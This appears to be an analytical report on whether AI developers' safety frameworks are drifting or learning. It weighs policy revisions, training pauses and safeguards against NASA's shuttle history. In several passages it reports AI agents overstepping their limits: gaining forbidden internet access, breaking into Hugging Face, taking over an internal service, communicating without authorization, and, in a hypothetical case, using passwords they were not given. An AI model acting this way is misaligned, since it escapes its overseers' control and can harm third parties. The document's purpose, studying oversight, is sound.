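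In late September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Hours before announcing the pause, OpenAI disclosed that agents searching US government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. In one case, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

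KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI resumed training about four weeks later, with internet access barred. The company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". This is plausible, but OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

### Proposals for agreed limits

Developers and their staff also proposed ways to slow down together. On July 28, 2026, employees of frontier developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan (2026)). Within days it had 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison (2026)). Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praises the statement for separating preparation for a slowdown from a call to slow down immediately.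 That distinction probably attracted signatures, but it also meant that signing did not commit anyone to stop anything.

In November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed using perplexity to measure progress for shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives the actual next word a probability of one in ten, on a geometric average, has a perplexity of 10. Developers often use the logarithm of this number, called the loss. Pachocki suggested that companies adopt common limits, and that each company not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

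Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future* on November 30, writing that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

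Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss figures and offering to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argues that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them toward more reinforcement learning. The last objection is serious because developers measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, and unauthorized communication between OpenAI's agents grew worse during reinforcement learning. A company could therefore stay within a loss limit while training a model to behave that way.

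These proposals are weak evidence against drift. OpenAI did give something up by publishing the loss figures, since Pachocki acknowledges that they show competitors where the company stands. But publishing them did not make any model safer, and an offer to accept a limit if rivals do too does not constrain a company until they agree.

### Before harm or after it

The pauses and restrictions are better evidence, but their value depends on what had already gone wrong.

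| Precaution | What prompted it | Harm beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out dangerous help with weapons | No known attack of this kind |
| OpenAI's biology safeguards, June 2025 | Models were approaching the High threshold | No known attack of this kind |
| First OpenAI model treated as High in cybersecurity, February 2026 | The model's hacking ability | Attackers had used Anthropic's coding agent |
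| Restricted release of Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A leap in capability | The same attacks, with weaker models |
| OpenAI's two-week training pause, summer 2026 | The intrusion at Hugging Face | Yes |
| Delay to Astra, August 2026 | OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level | None by Astra, but the intrusion was recent |
| OpenAI's second training pause, September 2026 | A model got limited internet access | The intrusion two months earlier |

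The decisions about Opus 4 and Mythos Preview are the strongest evidence against drift. In both cases Anthropic gave something up before the model had hurt anyone. OpenAI also acted early with its biology measures, though in June 2025 it was still at the preparation stage.

OpenAI's later measures are harder to separate from the accident. In August the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but in the same briefing its head of research, Mia Glaese, said that everything it was doing was "intended to prevent something like Hugging Face from happening again" (Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident*). OpenAI's framework already required stronger safeguards for a Critical model, so the company might well have delayed Astra without the intrusion, though nobody can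 tell whether it would have been as strict.

The September pause is more encouraging than its place in the table suggests. In May, OpenAI staff saw agents get forbidden internet access, and testing continued for weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped training for about a month over limited internet access. Normalization of deviance would have made the response weaker. Less favorably, the configuration error came after OpenAI had announced stronger network isolation in August.

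OpenAI was under outside pressure by then. US lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website. Several senior safety staff had left the company. In Axios's *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, said that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort but that more researchers would have left without a pause. Precautions taken under pressure still protect people, but they may not last once public attention to the intrusion fades.

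### Whether safeguards kept pace with the models

A developer can add safeguards every year and still lose safety margin if its models become more dangerous faster than its safeguards improve. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

Anthropic's precautions were ahead of its models in 2025 because it had started work on the ASL-3 safeguards before it had a model that might need them. OpenAI's precautions were late in August 2026. Its framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, but the company had already trained a version of Astra when it concluded that the model might be Critical. Eleven days later, much of the work on Astra was still on hold because the systems it ran on did not meet the new security standard. OpenAI was right to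 stop that work, but it would have had to stop less of it if its safeguards had kept pace with the model's development.

Astra's improved refusals show how hard it is to measure whether safeguards are keeping up. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra let through about a fifth as many forbidden hacking requests as GPT-5.6 Sol. If each successful request could do five times as much damage with Astra, the gain would roughly cancel out. These figures exclude the added protection from classifiers and monitoring. To show that the total risk had not risen, OpenAI would need to estimate the damage as well as measure the refusal rate.

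### One standard up, another down

A company can tighten one precaution and relax another in the same month. Shortly before Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Opus 4, it loosened that standard's rule on insiders and dropped its promise to define the next level's tests in advance. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked whether the release broke the original promise, since Anthropic had applied the ASL-3 safeguards without deciding that the model needed them. Tightening safeguards can therefore leave it unclear which other obligations apply.

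OpenAI likewise stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk two months before it announced its stronger biology safeguards. These changes concern different dangers, so one does not offset the other, just as better classifiers against biological misuse cannot make up for weaker protection against a dishonest employee. A single judgment of a whole company would hide the fact that the evidence against drift is strong for biological misuse and weaker for theft by insiders.

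OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, just as a model was approaching the Critical level for the first time. According to Axios, the company explained that most of the document dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. OpenAI says it wants a broader approach that covers training as well as release. That would raise the standard, but a new document could also make the Critical level harder to reach.

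### What happens to a precaution later

A precaution is weaker evidence against drift if the company quietly removes it once attention has moved on. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 safeguards if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. This condition was reasonable because it depended on a finding about the model. Anthropic kept this kind of protection afterward, and its commitment to do so was the only firm promise that remained after it rewrote its policy in 2026.

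The restriction on Mythos was shorter. On June 9, 2026, about two months after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a similarly powerful model to the public as Claude Fable 5. The new model passed high-risk requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to mythos.one. This loosened the restriction but was consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that it needed new safeguards before a general release. Whether two months was long enough depends on how well those safeguards worked and how many of the flaws software companies had fixed, since repairing 10,000 flaws takes much longer than finding them.

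OpenAI expected some of Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and announced in advance that it would loosen them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. This is sensible if OpenAI checks that each change lets through few additional dangerous requests. But interruptions are easy to count because users complain about them, while a missed attack may lead to no complaint, so a company that adjusts its safeguards mainly in response to complaints will tend to weaken them.

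### Why a strong reaction to an accident proves little

After Challenger, NASA redesigned the booster joints and did not fly another shuttle for 32 months. Few precautions by any AI developer have been as demanding. Yet the agency went on to accept foam strikes as it had accepted O-ring erosion, and lost Columbia in 2003.

An accident exposes a particular fault and makes it very risky to ignore, so even an organization that has been drifting for years will usually fix it. But the schedules, budgets and reporting lines that led people to accept the fault may stay the same. Dillon and Tinsley's work on near misses suggests that people who react strongly to a disaster can still overlook the next warning.

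Acting before harm is different because a drifting company has little reason to do it. Its record looks good and the cost is immediate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when a danger cannot be ruled out, a learning company takes a costly precaution 60% of the time and a drifting one 20% of the time. After a public accident, the figures are 90% and 80%. Someone who starts out thinking that the two kinds of company are equally likely would then reason as follows:

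| What the company does | Odds that it is learning | Probability that it is learning |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts strongly to one accident | 9 to 8 | 53% |
| Takes one costly precaution before harm | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Takes three, on separate occasions | 27 to 1 | 96% |
| Takes three, but fails to act on a fourth occasion | 13.5 to 1 | 93% |
| Takes three, but fails to act on three others | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |

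The calculation treats each decision as independent, which is generous when the same few executives make all of them. It also requires counting the times a company had reason to act and did not, which are much harder to find than pauses because companies announce pauses. Anthropic's release of Opus 4.6 after a weak rule-out might be one such case, but this is disputable because the company also prepared a sabotage risk report for that model.

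## Telling drift from learning by observable signs

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tightened some precautions and loosened others, so the direction of a single change does not show whether a company is drifting or learning. Barkett and colleagues propose a partial test based on what came just before each change. A change that follows new safety information, such as a test result or an accident, suggests learning, while one that follows a competitive event, such as a rival's release, suggests normalization of deviance.

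Barkett and colleagues also predict what the revisions will contain. If a company is normalizing deviance, they expect its procedures to become more permissive and its clauses about competitors more entrenched, whereas a company that is learning would qualify or strengthen its capability thresholds. They leave testing these predictions to future work.

### Rules that are about to apply

Anthropic is the easiest company to test for drift because it dates its revisions and explains most of them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists eight revisions. The company mainly cites what rivals might do for only one of them, version 3.0. For most of the others, it cites experience with testing, a clearer view of the danger, or problems that came up in discussion, so its stated reasons suggest that it has mostly been learning.

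The timing of Anthropic's changes is less reassuring, because each came when a rule was about to constrain the company. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in the month it first had to apply the standard. It dropped the pause commitment two weeks after conceding that ruling out automated AI research required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It reworded its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons after its models had met the literal wording. It also made the threshold for automated research harder to reach, a week before the date by which METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed it. None of these changes had to follow a competitive event.

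That timing fits both explanations. Vague wording causes no trouble until a model gets close to a threshold, so a company that is learning will also find the faults in its rules at that point. But such a company should sometimes discover that a threshold was too high. In versions 3.1, 3.3 and 3.4, Anthropic clarified what a threshold meant, each time choosing a meaning that was harder for a model to meet. In version 3.1, for example, it decided that doubling the rate of progress meant doubling the pace of AI progress as a whole, not the productivity of researchers.

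Three cases are too few to prove a bias, and Anthropic did declare in November that it had met the research threshold. But the cases show a gap in Barkett and colleagues' prediction, which counts a qualified threshold as a sign of learning even though a company can keep adding qualifications until hardly any model reaches the threshold.

### Eight signs

Reasons and dates are only two of the things an outsider can check. The table sets out eight signs and what each explanation predicts.

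| Sign | If the company is drifting | If the company is learning | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason given | It cites rivals, cost or a clean record | It cites a finding about the danger or the precaution | Changelogs and announcements |
| Timing | Changes follow rivals' releases | Changes follow test results, incidents or research | Dates of revisions, releases and incidents |
| Criteria | It picks the pass mark after seeing the result | It publishes the pass mark beforehand and keeps to it | Older frameworks and system cards |
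| Response to bad news | Good results loosen rules, while bad results lead only to more study | Good and bad results both change the rules | What the company did after each incident or failed test |
| Evidence about the new model | It relies on the record of earlier models | It tests the new model | System cards and outside testers' reports |
| Burden of proof | Someone must show danger to stop a release | The company must show safety to proceed | Wording of rule-outs and release decisions |
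| Anomalies | It renames them or treats them as a familiar nuisance | It finds the cause and can predict when they will recur | Incident reports, then later incidents |
| Announcement | Readers must compare versions to find the change | It lists each change and its direction | Marked-up versions and independent archives |

Some of these signs can be misleading. A company may publish a pass mark beforehand, for example, but make an exception once a model fails. Gallagher describes such a case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, drawing on Watchtower, the nonprofit Midas Project's tracker of AI companies' policies. In August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time, and said the limit did not apply to a coding model.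 In June 2026, xAI replaced the numerical limit with a general statement about acceptable risk, without publishing an explanation.

It can also be unclear what counts as a new model. In February 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, Google first said that its tests of the older model applied, then added that further tests had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this new model. If so, users had the new model for a week while Google cited its evaluation of the older one.

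The burden of proof can differ between two safeguards on the same model, so that uncertainty about the model's abilities leads a developer to apply one and omit the other. In February 2026, OpenAI applied its High-level cybersecurity safeguards to a coding model although, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex* report, it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework also required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards were meant only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure.

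### What trackers of policy changes have found

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to code these revisions. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced individual commitments through twelve revisions by seven of the companies. Of the 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a nonbinding section. The 75% excludes the 173 new commitments that the companies added.

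Zhu then checked whether the company's own account of each revision disclosed every change. xAI gave no account of any of its four revisions. In the other eight revisions, the company never mentioned the subject of 30% of the changes. For another 34%, it named the subject but not the change or its direction. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one threshold as AI progress speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. It removed the number and the dates, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

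Companies failed to clearly announce 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Zhu argues that structural secrecy cannot explain this difference, because it would hide both kinds of change alike. But companies left almost the same share of each kind entirely unmentioned, at 33% and 30%. The difference is therefore in how clearly they described the changes they did mention, which is weak evidence that anyone was hiding them.

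These figures depend on judgment. Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding and all the independent checks, and Zhu, who wrote the coding rules, made the final decisions. Zhu counted commitments that became stronger in one way and weaker in another as weakened, though leaving these out lowers the 75% only to 70%.

A bigger limitation for telling drift from learning is that Zhu's method counts the removal of a useless rule the same as the removal of a vital one. Zhu coded the direction of each change but did not do the matching to incidents or rivals' releases that Barkett and colleagues' test requires. Zhu's study does support one of Barkett and colleagues' predictions. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, unlike the previous version, lets the company weigh a model's added risk against the risk competitors' models already pose when deciding whether to deploy it.

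Developers sometimes revise a published safety framework without changing its version number, as Meta had done by late March 2025. The original covered models that "match or" exceed the most capable ones, and the revision deleted "match or", leaving only models that exceed them. Frequent automated archiving would catch such edits. Open Terms Archive's *GenAI EU* collection already checks the terms of use of twelve AI services twice a day, but it does not cover safety frameworks.

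Watchtower records unannounced edits and looks for broken promises. Gallagher concludes from its cases that companies seem to break commitments that conflict with releasing a model. The cases show that this happens but not how often, because a tracker of violations leaves out the times when a company kept an inconvenient promise.

### Four decisions compared

The next table applies the signs to four decisions. "Unknown" means that the company has not published enough to judge.

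| Sign | Anthropic drops its pause commitment, February 2026 | Anthropic's rule-outs using staff surveys, from November 2025 | OpenAI resumes hacking tests, July 7, 2026 | Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason given | Drift: mainly rivals | Learning: the old tasks had become too easy | Unknown | Learning: it could not rule out the danger |
| Timing | Mixed: stricter rules were close to applying | Mixed: the method changed as models passed the tests | Mixed: after a repair, but within two days | Learning: before any known harm |
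| Criteria | Drift: the policy's own condition for an exception had not arisen | Mixed: a pass mark in November, none in February | Unknown | Mixed: a written standard, loosened that month |
| Response to bad news | Drift: harder rule-outs, then a weaker promise | Learning: a sabotage report | Mixed: it fixed the software but not the agents' behavior | Learning: stronger safeguards |
| Evidence about the new model | Does not apply | Learning: staff used the model itself | Unknown | Learning: tests of Opus 4 were inconclusive |
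| Burden of proof | Mixed: depends on what rivals do | Mixed: Anthropic made the case, but a doubtful answer counted as "no" | Unknown | Learning: doubt was enough to act |
| Anomalies | Does not apply | Mixed: it questioned only the "yes" answers | Drift: treated as a software fault | Does not apply |
| Announcement | Mixed: it explained the main change but not many others | Learning: it published the weaknesses | Mixed: disclosed seven weeks later | Learning: announced with reasons |

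The pause commitment shows the most signs of drift. Karnofsky points out in *responsible scaling policy v3* that the policy had always included a warning that rivals' conduct might lead Anthropic to drop key commitments. But Anthropic acted before that situation had arisen. Gallagher recounts that two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". Because they made this prediction in advance, it deserves more weight than an explanation made afterward. Even so, the signs suggest that Anthropic gave up a safety margin because of competition, more than that people there had stopped seeing the danger.

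The announcement of that change was also incomplete, despite its length. Zhu found 86 changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0, and Anthropic clearly identified only 28 of them in the announcement. For example, it did not mention dropping a promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its revisions, but not for this one, the largest.

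The staff surveys show why adding up the signs can mislead. Publishing its evidence counts in Anthropic's favor, but Anthropic was reporting that the evidence had become weak. The best sign of learning is its response to bad news. When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised a sabotage report for every later model that was clearly more capable, and it wrote one for Opus 4.6. But Karnofsky also acknowledged "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models fell short of the thresholds, though he does not believe Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. The fairest verdict is that the company learned that its tests were inadequate but kept releasing models before it had better ones.

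OpenAI's decision to resume testing has the most unknowns. It shows one clear sign of drift, which matters because agents soon found another way out. But to judge the decision, an outsider would need to know who approved it, what they had read and what would have made them wait.

The safeguards for Opus 4 are the clearest case of learning, but they are also the case Anthropic had the most reason to publicize. A fair test of a company would use all its decisions over a period, or a random sample of them.

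### How much the timing of revisions can prove

An example shows how to weigh the dates of policy changes. Suppose a company has loosened its policy six times, five of them within a month after a rival's major release. Suppose also that a drifting company makes 60% of such changes in that window because the releases prompt them, while a learning company makes 30% of them then by coincidence.

Each of the five changes is twice as likely at a drifting company as at a learning one. The sixth fell outside the window, which happens with 70% of changes at a learning company and 40% at a drifting one, so it favors learning. Multiplying these ratios gives odds of about 18 to 1 for drift. Someone who initially thought drift and learning were equally likely should now put the probability of drift at 95%.

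This assumes that the company made six separate decisions. If three of the five changes were a rewrite and two updates that carried it out, those three reflect one decision and count once. The evidence could be even weaker if all five came from a single change of strategy.

| How the six revisions count | Odds for drift | Probability of drift |
|---|---|---|
| Six decisions, five of them after a rival's release | 18 to 1 | 95% |
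| Four decisions, three of them after a rival's release | 4.6 to 1 | 82% |
| Two decisions, one of them after a rival's release | 1.1 to 1 | 53% |

The result also depends on how often rivals release models. If several companies each release one every few weeks, almost any date falls within a month after some release. Suppose 95% of a drifting company's changes fall in that window, compared with 90% of a learning company's. Even if all six changes came after a rival's release, the probability of drift would rise only from 50% to 58%. A researcher could use a shorter window or count only releases that took customers from the company, but would have to choose the test before looking at the dates, because otherwise it would be easy to find one that gives the expected answer.

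### Why the signs can mislead

Most companies have revised their frameworks too few times for such a test. Five of the twelve developers in Zhu's collection had not published a revision, and OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Naver had each published one. Pooling revisions across companies gives more cases, but the companies copy each other and respond to the same laws, so their revisions are not independent.

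Safety information and competitive pressure tend to arrive together, because a more capable model brings new dangers and is also what a company needs to keep up with its rivals. Stelling and colleagues note that knowing why a commitment changed is especially important when the change comes close to a major release. That is also when drift and learning are hardest to tell apart. The most useful cases are those in which drift and learning would lead to different decisions. OpenAI's training pause in September 2026, for example, followed a safety failure and slowed the company relative to its rivals, so it is better evidence of learning than a change that was also good for business.

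Outsiders can see a company's published procedures but not its internal practice. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company might strengthen its internal procedures while simplifying its published ones, or do the reverse. Barkett and colleagues propose filling this gap with testimony from former employees, such as the OpenAI researchers Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders, and placing their accounts on the same timeline as policy changes and competitive events. Agreement between independent accounts would be informative. But people who leave in protest are more likely to speak publicly than those who stayed because they were satisfied, and their knowledge goes out of date. Leike, for example, left OpenAI in 2024.

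Companies may also manage how these signs look once they know people are watching for them. A company could wait a few weeks after a rival's release before loosening a rule, cite a safety finding it already had, or publish a pass mark it knows its next model will meet. Zhu warns that a company could also publish a marked-up copy of every edit without saying which edits matter.

Reasons, dates and announcements are the easiest signs to fake because they require only careful writing. It is harder to fake delaying a valuable model in response to bad news, or an explanation of an anomaly that correctly predicts when it will recur. Outsiders should therefore give these two signs more weight, although they often have to wait months to see them.

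## Measures against normalization of deviance

People can normalize deviance while following every rule, so Barkett and colleagues doubt that more rules will be enough to prevent it. Their recommendations mostly concern who makes safety decisions and what evidence those decisions require. Because these measures target how people come to accept faults, a developer can adopt them without knowing which fault will prove dangerous.

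### Eight measures and what they interrupt

A good record makes it tempting to excuse a bad test result, especially if nobody has defined what counts as one. Before a test begins, a developer can write down which results would stop the release and give a dated copy to someone outside the release team. Any later exception should have an end date, and renewing it should require evidence gathered since it was granted. An end date does little without that requirement. Before the Challenger accident, NASA's booster manager had to waive his launch constraint separately for each flight, but he could do so without new evidence about the seals.

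A premortem also counters false assurance. Staff imagine that the release has already caused a disaster, and each writes down how it happened. Barkett and colleagues recommend tracing a plausible chain of decisions that leads to the failure, because this forces people to state how much risk they have been accepting.

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to more people, or gives it more powerful tools, one step at a time. Barkett and colleagues warn that this can repeat NASA's mistake if the developer takes the next step unless someone proves it is dangerous. They want developers to require positive evidence of safety before each step and to set criteria in advance for going back a step.

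An anomaly log keeps people from getting used to unexplained behavior. Each anomaly has a named owner, who can't close the entry just by labeling the behavior "reward hacking" but must explain the cause and show that the explanation correctly predicts what happens next. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead the investigation of the most serious incidents or review it in depth. They would ask which training runs had reinforced the behavior and whether the planned remedy would address the cause. METR concedes that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

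Because of production pressure, the person who can stop a release should not report to the managers who want to ship it. A different person, who did not design the repair, should approve restarting work after a stop, since the repair's designer has a reason to believe it works. The approver should read every log entry about the affected system, including entries from other teams.

Requiring written answers to dissent helps counter structural secrecy, as in the Challenger launch, where the two senior managers responsible never heard that engineers had objected. Anyone can file an objection, the decision-maker must answer it in writing before proceeding, and both documents go to someone outside that chain of management.

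| Measure | What it interrupts | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria fixed before results | False assurance from success | A badly chosen limit can block a safe model | Managers rewrite the limit after a bad result |
| Exceptions that expire | One exception becoming a precedent | Gathering new evidence | Renewal becomes automatic |
| Anomaly log | Growing used to unexplained behavior | Investigators' time | Owners close entries by naming the behavior |
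| Separate authority to stop | Production pressure | Some unnecessary delays | The safety officer depends on product managers for money or promotion |
| Different person approves a restart | Pressure to resume | Hours or days of lost work | The approver reads only the repair team's summary |
| Written answers to dissent | Structural secrecy | Managers' time | Staff get formulaic replies and stop objecting |
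| Premortem | False assurance from success | A few hours before each release | Nobody changes the plan afterward |
| Staged release with positive evidence | A reversed burden of proof | Slower sales and slower learning from users | Early users are too few or too careful to reveal the problem |

The log could be the most expensive of these measures to run. If a developer records 500 anomalies a week and each takes two hours to explain, it needs 25 full-time investigators. It will probably have to group similar cases and study only a sample of the minor ones. But a minor case can be part of a serious pattern, as the first notes between OpenAI's agents were, so someone also has to look for patterns across the groups.

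### A failed test four days before a release

Suppose a company plans to release an AI agent on Friday. It has decided in advance that the rate at which the agent uses passwords it was not given must be below 1 in 1,000 runs, with 95% confidence. By the rule of three, 3,000 runs without a case would meet this standard. On Monday, the agent finds a password in a test system and uses it to read another team's files.

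| When | Who decides | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 10 a.m. | On-call engineer | Stops the test without needing anyone's permission |
| Monday, noon | Head of testing | Opens a log entry, names an investigator as its owner, and tells the release manager and the safety officer |
| Tuesday | Investigator | Blames an ambiguous instruction, and predicts that with a clear one the agent will leave passwords alone wherever it finds them |
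| Wednesday | Restart approver from another team | Checks earlier log entries and allows new tests, but only on isolated machines |
| Thursday, 3 p.m. | Investigator | Reports no cases in 3,000 runs of the original test, but four in 3,000 runs of new tests with passwords in other places |
| Thursday, 5 p.m. | Head of product | Asks for a two-week exception, arguing that the original fault is fixed; an engineer objects in writing |
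| Friday, 10 a.m. | Safety officer | Answers both in writing, refuses the exception and blocks the agent's release |

The investigator's explanation was partly right, like Thiokol's explanation of the O-ring erosion. A clear instruction stopped the behavior in the original test. But the prediction covered passwords wherever they appeared, and it failed, so the log entry stays open.

The head of product can still release a version without tools on Friday if that version has passed its own tests. They can also appeal to the board's safety committee, which must give its reasons in writing if it overrules the safety officer. The chief executive alone cannot overrule the officer, because the chief executive is also responsible for the schedule.

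Without these measures, the same company could easily have released the agent on time. The test team would have treated Monday's behavior as ordinary cheating, corrected the instruction, repeated the original test and seen a perfect result. Nobody would have broken a rule or hidden anything. With the measures in place, the release could still have gone ahead on Friday if the new tests had also found no problems.

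### How long NASA's reforms lasted

NASA's history after Challenger is a test of whether such measures last. The agency redesigned the boosters and set up a safety office at headquarters, whose head reported directly to NASA's administrator. It then flew 87 missions without losing a shuttle.

On January 16, 2003, about 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on February 1, hot gas entered the wing through the damaged area. Columbia broke apart, and its crew of seven died.

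The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that NASA had accepted foam strikes much as it had accepted O-ring erosion before the Challenger accident. The design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could damage the shuttle, but foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable images. As shuttles kept returning safely, managers came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, foam from the same part of the tank dented a booster. NASA ordered an investigation but did not classify the strike as an in-flight anomaly. It launched the next shuttle with the investigation still open and let the deadline slip until after Columbia's mission.

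The burden of proof had also reversed again. While Columbia was in orbit, managers did not pursue engineers' requests for images of the wing. The Board found that the engineers had to show the situation was unsafe, although they needed the images to do so.

The new safety office had not prevented this because it lacked direct authority over the shuttle program's safety work, which still depended on the program for money. NASA had changed who the head of safety reported to but had not given that person control of the decisions. Over about a decade, the program had also lost roughly 40% of its purchasing power while facing a tight schedule for building the International Space Station.

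The Board therefore recommended an independent technical authority. It would set the shuttle's technical requirements and be the only body that could waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify independently that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The people who would have to delay a flight because of a foam strike could then no longer decide that the strike was routine.

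NASA adopted a version of this idea, and the next few years were encouraging. When the first flight after the accident shed another large piece of foam in July 2005, the agency stopped flying for almost a year, even though the foam had missed the shuttle. Before the next flight, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety formally opposed launching because of the remaining foam risk. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because the crew could take shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Their objection had still reached the person making the decision, unlike the objections raised before the Challenger launch.

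NASA lost no shuttle in the 22 flights between the Columbia accident and the program's end in 2011, but that is too few flights to show that its reforms worked. The record is compatible with a risk of up to about 13% per flight. The reforms were also never tested over a period as long as the 17 years between the Challenger and Columbia accidents.

### What AI developers have adopted

OpenAI's new incident response deals most directly with the decisions that went wrong in July 2026, when the company resumed hacking tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. In its August report, OpenAI says it will define which kinds of misbehavior staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who decides whether to stop or resume work. It is also building tools to halt a class of tests at once, and to end a test automatically if paged staff do not answer.

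OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But staff had received an alert on June 27 and let the run continue, so deciding who must stop a run may matter more than alerting staff sooner. OpenAI's plan does not require the person who approves a restart to be independent of the team that wants it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires external review of the reasoning in a Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. In November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for "highly capable", but it based that statement on expected future models, so it is unclear whether a report on its current models would need a review.

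The reviewers usually start too late to affect the decision. They get a Risk Report within a week of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receiving it, normally after Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. That officer also interprets the policy, approves decisions to develop and release models, and receives reports that the company has broken the policy. Although staff can send such reports to another executive instead, Anthropic has combined powers that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted to keep separate.

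The reviews have still been candid. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. METR (2026) published an updated version alongside the original in May, three months after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the main model concerned. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

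Outsiders can also reveal a difference between what a company publishes and what it tells its own staff. In August, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private report added that a true figure above two seemed plausible. Because METR had read both reports, it was able to suggest that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

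Six METR staff have worked inside Anthropic since October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes their access as employee-like, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to redact some sensitive information. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August Risk Report, it had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had required redactions and whether the missing information mattered to the findings. That right makes redaction less useful for hiding a disagreement.

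Examiners inside a company can see problems that a test just before release would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the behavior behind the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on how staff respond to an alarm, which no test of a model can measure.

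OpenAI named four outside assessors in November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models undermine attempts to align or control them, during training, testing and internal use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they may publicly explain the limits on their work.

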